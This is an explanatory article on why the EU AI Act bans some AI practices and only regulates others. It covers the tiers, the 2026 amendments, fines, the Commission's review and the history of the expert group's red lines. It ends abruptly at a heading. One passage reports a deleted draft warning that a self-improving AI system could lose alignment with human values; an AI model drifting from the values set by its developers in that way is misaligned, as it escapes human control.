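# Why the EU AI Act bans some AI practices and only regulates others

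## What the AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU and the businesses and public bodies that use them. Firms based elsewhere must also comply if they sell into the EU or if customers there use their systems' output. The Act bans ten practices and permits all other uses of AI. Many of the permitted uses must meet strict conditions, but most face hardly any.

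Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amend the draft, and both must accept the same text before it becomes law. They usually agree on that text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that includes the Commission. A regulation such as the AI Act then directly binds companies and authorities in every member state.

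The AI Act took a little over three years to complete this procedure. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. According to the document database European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, which Parliament endorsed on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The law that amended the Act in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took about eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Parliament's final resolution on the law, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), refers to a letter of 13 May in which the Council committed to approving the negotiated text. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

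Any change to the list of bans has to be made this way. The list of high-risk uses is easier to change because the Commission may amend it by delegated act, without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Omnibus itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, and none of them concerns the bans.

### The tiers

The Act is risk-based, so the duties it imposes grow with the risk. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For the highest-risk practices, listed in Article 5, nobody may sell or use AI in the EU unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

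The next tier down is high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, gives two ways for a system to fall into this tier. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU safety law before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must meet certain requirements before such a system goes on sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life, quality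 criteria for the training and testing data, and technical documentation. Human oversight is also required.

A system in one of the eight areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, lists software that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form as exempt. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

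The third tier carries only transparency duties. For example, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. All other systems, such as spam filters and video games, are subject only to a general duty to support the AI skills of staff.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, have separate rules that apply however the model is later used. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which count as posing "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of the ten bans targets general-purpose models as such.

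Neither the AI Act's bans nor its lighter rules apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems built solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems are exempt from many of the Act's duties but are still subject to the bans in Article 5.

### The ten prohibited practices

The German regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, describes the 2024 bans as covering manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance that inherently violate fundamental rights and EU values. How legislators decide that a practice meets that description is a matter of its own. The amended article, as it stands in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits the following. Eight of the bans date from 2024:

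1. Using hidden or deceptive techniques to push people into decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
2. Exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same kind of harm.
3. Social scoring: rating people over time on their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context.
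4. Predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits.
5. Building or expanding facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
6. Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting individuals by their biometric data (physical or behavioural traits such as face or gait) to infer their race, their religious, philosophical or political views, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union.
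8. Real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, in practice mostly live facial recognition, outside a few listed purposes.

The Omnibus added two more in 2026:

9. Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.
10. Generating child sexual abuse material.

Nine of the ten bans cover both supplying and using a system. The ban on live identification covers only use, so a company may still sell such a system. Police may use it for the listed purposes, such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

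### Near-identical systems on different sides

*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, argues that Article 5 excludes certain practices and also, in some way, sets the scope of the high-risk category. Much of Annex III supports this. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission compares banned and high-risk uses of biometrics, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The table below extends the comparison to all ten bans. The permitted uses come mostly from *Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the official list, and from the examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* and its page on law enforcement.

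| Prohibited practice | Closest permitted relative | Treatment of the relative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation by hidden or deceptive techniques | A system meant to influence how people vote | High-risk |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | A system that scores a person's vulnerability to trafficking, to help police prevent it | High-risk |
| Social scoring | Credit scoring; deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits | High-risk |
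| Predicting crime from profiling alone | Reoffending scores for people already in detention | High-risk |
| Indiscriminate scraping of faces to build a database | Comparing a photo with internet pictures already indexed in a database | High-risk |
| Reading the emotions of workers or pupils | Reading the emotions of customers | High-risk |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | Inferring the stage of a disease from a patient's gait | High-risk |
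| Live facial recognition by police in public, with exceptions | Searching recorded footage for a suspect afterwards | High-risk |
| Intimate images of a person without consent | The same images with the person's explicit consent | Transparency duty: machine-readable mark |
| Child sexual abuse material | Generation by police for an investigation, or by testers checking a system's safeguards, where national law gives a defence | Outside the ban |

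The first two pairs in the table are only loosely matched. The bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on the harm a system does, so they could cover almost any kind of system and have no obvious regulated counterpart. The pairs further down are much more alike, and in some, both practices use the same technology.

The European Commission counts call-centre software as high-risk if it judges customers' moods from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. The Act bans an employer from using the same software to infer the emotions of its own agents at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The purpose matters as well as the place. For example, police forces may use wearable sensors to monitor their officers' stress levels for occupational health, and the Commission puts that use outside both the ban and the high-risk tier.

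For facial recognition, the rules depend mainly on timing. Police can match the faces of a crowd against a watchlist as people walk past only under one of the exceptions to the ban. A system that compares a stadium's recordings with a database after an incident at a football match is high-risk. For crime prediction, the rules depend on the evidence behind the score. A tool that rates a person's likelihood of offending from profiling alone is illegal. A tool that scores a young suspect's likelihood of reoffending after an arrest is high-risk because, the European Commission reasons, verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. A tool that predicts which neighbourhood will see burglaries next week, without naming anyone, is not high-risk.

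The line between banned and high-risk systems can be unclear even in the Commission's own examples. Its page on biometrics classes as high-risk an airport camera system that infers travellers' ethnic origin from their gait or face and assigns them to categories, partly to build aggregate passenger profiles. Yet the Act bans inferring race from biometric data. The likely explanation is that the ban covers only systems that categorise people individually, but this system assigns each traveller to a category before aggregating the data, so a company that relied on the example would be taking a risk.

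### Dates of application and fines

The Act applies in stages, and the Omnibus changed the dates of several. The table combines the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles, with the Omnibus's new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
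| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; penalties for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; the marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

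The original bans applied for six months before any authority could enforce them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Because of this delay, an employer that reads its customers' emotions in December 2026 has another year before the high-risk requirements apply to the system, though data protection law already applies. An employer that reads its agents' emotions is already breaking the law. Even after December 2027, a high-risk system that was already on the market will have to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The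 bans apply to older systems as well as new ones.

Fines are also larger for prohibited practices, at up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's total worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these figures also apply to the two new bans. For breaches of the high-risk or transparency duties, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros therefore risks a fine of up to 140 million euros for a prohibited practice and up to 60 million for breaching those duties.

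For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros could pay at most 700,000 euros for a prohibited practice. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category, but only for the lesser breaches. If a small mid-cap breaks a ban, the maximum is still the higher figure.

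## The legal test for banning a practice instead of regulating it

The AI Act sets out detailed criteria for classing a use of AI as high-risk, including the probability of harm and the benefits of the use. For bans, it gives only a short statement of reasons, from which the Commission has had to work out its own test. In principle, neither probability nor benefits count under that test.

### How a use becomes high-risk

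Recital 52, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, sets out the general rule for classifying stand-alone AI systems as high-risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 52 Classification and regulation of high-risk AI systems*). A system is high-risk if its intended purpose poses a high risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, considering both the severity of the possible harm and its probability, and if it is used in one of the areas that the Act lists in advance.

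According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use to the list in Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. The uses that legislators chose in 2024 therefore set the minimum risk for later additions.

To make the comparison, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. Several concern how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it is easy to reverse, and whether it has already happened or caused significant concern. Others include whether the people affected can opt out and how much power the system's user has over them. The Commission also looks at how widely companies use the system, what data it processes and how far it acts without a human. The last two criteria, which can count against listing, are the system's likely benefit to individuals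 or society and how well existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers redress.

Some organisations have told the Commission that Annex III does not clearly cover tenant-screening software. The case for adding it is that applicants need somewhere to live, often cannot avoid the screening and have less power than the landlord. But the Commission would still have to show that the software belongs in one of the annex's eight areas and that its risk matches that of a use already listed, such as credit scoring.

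Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act that adds a use, and either can extend this period by three months. Under the rules as amended in 2026, the Commission has the power to adopt such acts for five years from 1 August 2024. This power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot add a ninth area by delegated act.

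### How a practice becomes prohibited

According to recital 28 of the AI Act, manipulative, exploitative and social control practices are "particularly harmful and abusive" and should be prohibited because they contradict EU values, such as human dignity, equality and the rule of law, and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The recital acknowledges that AI has many beneficial uses, but its reasons for a ban do not include benefits, the probability of harm or safeguards.

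The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the banned practices violate rights and values "by their inherent nature", a phrase that is not in recital 28. If the violation lies in the practice itself, testing and human oversight cannot cure it, which would explain why legislators banned the practice instead of classifying it as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

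Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions. The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, so they depend partly on probability. The ban on social scoring depends on what the score leads to. Four more of the original eight bans have exceptions. The ban on building facial recognition databases has no harm threshold or exception, but it covers only untargeted scraping. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Article 5 prohibits practices, whereas the high-risk rules classify systems. Changing how software is used can therefore be enough to take it out of a ban.

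Only a new law can change the list of bans in Article 5, because Parliament and the Council did not give the Commission delegated power to amend it. The EU's founding treaties allow such delegation only for the "non-essential" elements of a law. Under Article 112 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission must still assess the bans and the Annex III list of high-risk uses once a year and propose amendments where necessary. It can fill a gap in Annex III itself if the gap falls within one of the eight areas listed there, but it can only report a gap in Article 5 and propose a law to fill it.

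### The Commission's first review

The first of these assessments was due in August 2025, but the Commission missed the deadline, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported. It appeared on 20 May 2026 with the number COM(2026) 234. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that the Act has no explicit criteria for changing the bans and infers them from the law's rationale. It sets at least two conditions, and a proposal for a new ban must meet both:

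1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or Charter rights, and no existing ban covers it.
2. A gap remains even after taking other EU legislation into account.

Because of the second condition, a practice can be abusive enough to ban and still stay off the list. One government suggested considering a ban on AI built to create or spread malware that could damage essential infrastructure, break into databases or threaten people's fundamental rights. The Commission judged that other EU laws, such as the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover these risks sufficiently. It kept monitoring the issue.

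This answer is open to question, because the Commission concedes in the same report that other EU laws address problems from different angles and are enforced differently, so they might not deal fully with an unacceptable AI practice. The 2013 directive makes attacks on computer systems a crime. A ban under Article 5 would also expose any company that put a banned system on the market to the Act's highest fines. The Commission did not examine whether this would add anything to existing law.

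For evidence, the Commission consulted national governments and the public, and analysed reports of AI incidents. The governments gave their views through the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. At a meeting in May 2025, most of the representatives present saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was a lack of experience with the bans, which had applied for only three months and were not yet being enforced. They were asking for more time, which is weaker than endorsing the existing list.

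The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Organisations sent 409 of them, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society groups. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and most did not ask to remove any. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as considering the list sufficient, so the remaining respondents, nearly 90%, were not necessarily happy with it.

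Many of the proposals concerned emotion recognition. Several respondents wanted to extend the ban to sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act classifies the technology as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that high-risk status fails to protect people's rights there. But the high-risk requirements did not apply yet, so nobody could have produced such evidence.

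The incident reports came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports of harm from public sources, mainly the news media. It recorded 3,791 incidents worldwide between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted these into six categories but gave only rough proportions because many of the summaries were too brief to classify precisely.

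| Category | Approximate share | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Set aside |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | 10% | Set aside |
| Covered by the transparency duties, such as unmarked deepfakes | Not given | Set aside |
| Hypothetical risks that had caused no harm when reported | Not given | Excluded |
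| Potentially relevant to the bans | 20% | Assessed further |
| Potentially relevant to Annex III | 10% | Assessed further |

About 760 incidents were thus potentially relevant to the bans. Existing bans seemed to cover some of them, such as live facial recognition and emotion recognition at work, and others had too little detail to judge. Many involved abusive practices that Article 5 did not clearly cover. The Commission singled out sexual deepfakes (discussed in a later section) and AI-assisted fraud. It thought the bans on manipulation and exploitation might already cover fraud if the victim's financial loss was significant and the AI system plausibly caused it. National authorities will decide how large a loss counts as significant.

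The Commission chose to exclude hypothetical incidents and limit its further analysis to damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur because of an incident. This suits a database of news reports, some of which are speculative, but the Act does not require harm to have occurred. Under Article 7, "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm can count towards high-risk status, and the bans on manipulation and exploitation cover harm that is only reasonably likely. A danger that has never materialised could enter the review only if a government or a respondent raised it, as one government did with malware.

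In its conclusions, the Commission identified only one potential gap in the bans, concerning sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. By then, the Council had committed to approving a text that banned both. The Commission considered it too early to assess other practices, and its evidence was about a year old when it published. The next review is due in 2026.

Critics have focused on the high-risk half of the review. One government had asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that most fit none of the uses in Annex III, although those that qualify as medical devices must meet strict rules and the most harmful might already be illegal as manipulation. It promised close monitoring. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objects that such chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall outside the high-risk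 rules. Even if the Commission agreed that the harm was severe enough, it could add the chatbots to Annex III by delegated act only if they fit one of the eight areas.

### Bans as a matter of costs and benefits

Neither recital 28 nor the review explains why some harmful practices should be beyond the reach of safeguards. One possible explanation is economic. Regulators should permit a use of AI if there is at least one safeguard, s, for which

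B − c(s) − p(s)H > 0

and should ban it if there is none. B is the benefit of the use to society, in a common unit such as euros. The safeguard s must be feasible for companies and checkable by authorities, and c(s) is its cost, including the cost of supervision. The probability of harm that remains with the safeguard in place is p(s), and H is the size of the harm if it occurs. A ban that everyone obeys scores zero, since it removes both the benefit and the harm.

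In an example with invented figures, software that ranks job applicants saves employers 10 million euros a year (B) but could systematically reject qualified older applicants, a harm of 40 million euros (H).

| Safeguard | c(s), € million | p(s) | p(s)H, € million | B − c(s) − p(s)H, € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | −10 |
| Bias tests and human review | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | +4 |

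Without a safeguard, society would be better off with a ban. With tests and review, the software is worth permitting, which is roughly how the Act treats recruitment tools. The result stays positive as long as p(s) is below 0.2. But if inspectors cannot tell whether staff really review the rankings or just click to approve them, the safeguard is no longer checkable. If no other safeguard works, the software should then be banned, even though its benefit and harm are the same as before.

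Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, similarly described the draft law as denying market access when the risks are too high to be reduced enough by other measures. The fullest account of this kind is by Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They interpret the Act as weighing a system's potential harm to rights against its purpose, and then weighing the remaining risk against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. On their reading, the right tier is the lowest one that keeps the risk acceptable. Their best evidence is the exceptions to the bans. An employer that infers its workers' emotions for medical reasons intrudes on them as much as one that does so to rate their performance, but only the second breaks the law, because the benefits differ.

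The Commission's answer on emotion recognition in migration also fits this account, because it wanted evidence that the high-risk safeguards were not enough. If a practice inherently violates rights, the quality of the safeguards should make no difference.

The main difficulty with the formula is putting numbers into it. Courts sometimes award money for the violation of a right. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But it is hard to see what sum would represent damage to democracy or free expression, and the Commission said in 2021 that it could not express the Act's effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead. Ranking makes it possible to compare one intrusion with another, but not to determine whether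 a benefit of 10 million euros outweighs either of them.

### Bans as limits on what may be weighed

The alternative is to treat rights as constraints. Legislators first rule out acts that violate a right, then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the rest. If social scoring violates a right, it stays wrong even if the scores are accurate and the benefit rises from 10 million euros to 10 billion.

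The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be proportionate and to respect the essence of that right. Judging proportionality involves weighing harms against benefits, but the essence of a right is supposed to be protected whatever the benefit. Gasiola and colleagues try to fit this into their framework by treating harm to the core of a right as always outweighing a system's purpose. This concedes most of what a defender of the rights view wants, because there is nothing left to weigh if no benefit could ever be large enough.

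The exceptions are awkward for the rights view. If live facial recognition in a public square violates the dignity of the people walking through it, it does so just as much when the police are looking for a kidnapped child. A defender can reply that the child has rights too, and that only another right or an important public interest can justify an exception. The Act partly supports this reply. Its exceptions for emotion recognition and live identification concern health, safety, missing people and serious crime, and none lets an employer or a police force justify the technology because it saves money. The rights view therefore limits which benefits can count, but somebody still has to weigh the child's rights against those of everyone in the square.

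A ban also limits rights, including companies' freedom to conduct a business and users' freedom of expression, so it too must be proportionate. When the European Union added the two bans in 2026, legislators defended them as proportionate, saying they were "closely tailored" and respected the essence of both freedoms. Legislators therefore have a legal reason to word a ban narrowly even when they consider the practice indefensible.

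### Whether the Act is really risk-based

If some bans rest on rights and not on risk, "risk-based" may not be the right name for the law. Gasiola and colleagues cite Kaminski on the growing use of risk as a regulatory technique, especially for AI, and De Gregorio and Dunn for a distinction between two roles of risk. Risk can be the reason for having rules at all, or the scale that sets how strict they are, and one law can use it in both ways. They cite Ebers for the point that the scale also reflects the burden on companies and regulators.

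Other scholars give reasons to doubt that the Act's tiers reflect calculated risk. Mahler traces the Act's definition of risk to a technical tradition that assumes risk is calculated, but legislators set the tiers by abstract judgement. Gasiola and colleagues add that the Commission has not published a method for calculating risk at any point from its original impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. Yeung and Bygrave regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries, which makes it doubtful that they can be measured.

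Article 5 does not ban practices according to their expected risk, the standard measure that multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. On that measure, a terrible but very unlikely harm can score lower than a common nuisance, yet the ban on live facial recognition applies however unlikely it is that anyone suffers harm. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act is still risk-based but puts severity first. Legislators pick out the uses with the most severe effects, and probability matters only afterwards, for instance when a company claims that its system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk.

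This reply explains why some bans don't mention probability, but not where the line between banned and high-risk falls. An AI safety component in a power or water network could kill people if it failed, yet it is only high-risk, while using AI to infer a call-centre worker's mood is banned. Severity alone would suggest the opposite. A cost-benefit theorist would say that engineers can test the safety component and that society gains a great deal from it. A rights theorist would say that a failure in the network is an accident, whereas intruding on the worker is the software's purpose. Either explanation is better than one based only on the Act's own definition of risk, which fits the high-risk rules better than the bans in Article 5.

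The choice of theory matters in practice because companies make many of the estimates themselves. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition of probability suits it. If one chatbot conversation in 100,000 causes harm, a company could cite the tiny risk per conversation, even though some harm is almost certain over a million conversations. It could also collect little data, observe no harm and estimate the probability as zero. Some of the most serious dangers, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon, are too rare or too new for anyone to measure their probability.

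When a ban does not depend on the probability of harm, companies do not have to estimate it. An employer that infers its workers' moods, for example, cannot defend itself by showing that harm is unlikely. Under the bans on manipulation and exploitation, a company has to judge for itself whether significant harm is reasonably likely before it can tell whether they apply to its product.

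## How the first list of bans was drawn up, 2018 to 2021

The Commission had no published test for deciding which practices to ban when it drew up the first list. Suggestions came from an expert group it had appointed, from campaigners and from members of the European Parliament. Commission officials then chose which suggestions to include in the April 2021 proposal and explained their choice in about three pages of the impact assessment.

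### The expert group's red lines

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Its 52 members had to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommendations on policy and investment. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI under any circumstances. The journalists Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops. Their candidates included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and covert AI systems, which conceal that they are machines.

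An early version of the guidelines still contained such a list. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, mentions a leaked draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", covering uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft the group published for consultation on 18 December 2018, the section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI".

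The published version, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), opens the section with a notice that members disagreed about how much concern the listed uses raised. The group also qualified its position on three of the four candidates. It had strong concerns about identifying people automatically without a clear legal basis, but thought this could be desirable for detecting fraud, money laundering or the financing of terrorism. It objected to public authorities rating citizens' "moral personality" on a large scale, especially without a legitimate purpose, but accepted scoring in limited areas, such as schools and driving licences, if the procedure was transparent and, ideally, people could opt out. It supported Parliament's call for a binding common position on human control of autonomous weapons, but noted that such weapons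 could reduce collateral damage. On covert AI, the fourth candidate, it said without qualification that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, do not contain the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "tensions" between ethical principles, which developers should weigh up and document. One remnant of the original idea survived. In slides from March 2019, hosted by the European Parliament, Metzinger noted that the non-negotiable red lines were gone, but that there could still be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off.

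Two members of the group have described how the words were removed. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that the chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger recalled industry representatives saying, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, declined to comment. The successive drafts confirm the deletion, but the account of how it happened comes from Metzinger and Pachl, who are not neutral witnesses because both wanted stricter rules, and industry's side is missing.

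Metzinger called the guidelines the best document of their kind in the world but objected to what companies gained from them. Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for ethical debates that companies hold to delay or prevent binding law.

### The deleted section on long-term risks

The December 2018 draft also had a short section on "potential longer-term concerns", with three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but that the harm could in some instances be very high. In a footnote, it warned that a self-improving system could lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had implemented those values carefully.

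The group suggested only that Europe keep these areas under consideration and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them. It did not propose a ban. Even so, the draft describes the section as "highly controversial" among the members. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The final guidelines reduced the section to a footnote, which records that some members saw artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic".

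Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger as saying that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, shared Metzinger's disappointment, having worked with him on texts for the guidelines that were left out of the final version.

The footnote suggests that many members simply did not believe in the scenarios. This deletion can't be attributed to industry in the same way as the first, because Dignum and Floridi were academics, though EUobserver found that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and that Floridi had declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. Floridi replied that funders had no influence on the work.

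### Industry's share of the seats

Critics blamed the group's membership for the weak guidelines, but accounts of that membership differ because it changed over time and not everyone counts lobby groups as industry.

| Who counted | Members | From industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides, companies only | 52 | 23 | 44% |
| Klöver and Fanta, companies and lobby groups | 52 | 26 | 50% |
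| EUobserver, all business interests | 56 | 26 | 46% |
| The Commission, final membership | 50 | 23 | 46% |

The last row comes from a written answer to Parliament by Breton (2022), the commissioner for the internal market. EUobserver's total of 56 probably includes people who left and their replacements. On all of these counts, industry held close to half the seats and never as many as two thirds.

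Industry was still the largest bloc. Breton counted 17 seats for academia, six for civil society and four for public bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only because one of its member unions gave up a place. Internal documents that EUobserver obtained show that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. Breton defended the outcome by saying that the group's work went beyond ethics and needed companies of different types and sizes.

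The exact share probably mattered less than how the group worked. According to its timetable for early 2019, the group aimed for consensus on each chapter. When a group wants everyone to agree, a credible threat to leave can be enough to remove a word, whether 23 companies or two professors make it.

### The call to ban mass scoring

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its second document, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, on 26 June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had taken opposite sides over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting it. The work had started late because the group had interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the ethics guidelines.

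In this document, the group did call for a ban. According to a press report republished by Access Now, a digital rights organisation, two of the group's few concrete recommendations were that the EU should ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI and limit mass surveillance. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* adds that the group also spoke out against lethal weapons.

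Social scoring was probably the easiest practice to agree to ban, because most people associated it with the Chinese government rather than with a European product. However, the recommendation was vague. One question raised in the press report was whether a ban would also cover insurers, lenders and social media platforms, which all rate people in some way. Fanny Hidvegi, who represented Access Now in the group, said that the document lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms".

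The Commission later cited this recommendation in support of its ban on social scoring. This is the clearest case of a proposed ban that passed from the expert group into the law, although the group's members had first dropped social scoring as a red line.

### The facial recognition moratorium

In January 2020, the news site Euractiv obtained a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy document that sets out options before a legislative proposal. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'* reports that the draft suggested a future law could prohibit companies and public bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years". During that time, the EU would look for a sound method of assessing the technology's effects and ways to manage its risks.

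Such a moratorium bans a practice until it is known whether safeguards can make it acceptable, whereas Metzinger's red lines ban a practice permanently on the grounds that it is wrong. The moratorium also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology, at least until the period ends.

The moratorium was perhaps never a strong candidate. The draft listed five options:

1. A voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
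2. Specific rules for public administration and for facial recognition.
3. Binding requirements for high-risk applications.
4. Changes to safety and liability law.
5. A system of public oversight.

The Commission thought a combination of the last three options was most likely, which left out the one on facial recognition. A moratorium on facial recognition would also have disrupted plans in Germany and France. Germany wanted to introduce automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was preparing a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance.

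The finished White Paper of 19 February 2020 does not mention a moratorium. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quotes Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, who instead announced "a broad European debate" on the circumstances, if any, that might justify facial recognition. Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, replied that the EU should stop the deployment of mass surveillance tools until it fully understood their effects. Two ethicists from the expert group were disappointed with the White Paper as a whole, and complained two months later in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

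Technology companies wanted less regulation. Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don't comply* (2021) reports that Google criticised measures in the White Paper and considered existing rules and self-regulation sufficient in "the vast majority of instances". Microsoft urged the EU to rely on existing laws as much as possible, but accepted that the law should require transparency about risks for high-risk uses if developers did not provide it voluntarily. These positions concern AI regulation in general, so they do not show that either company brought about the end of the moratorium, which the national plans could explain just as well.

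### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objection

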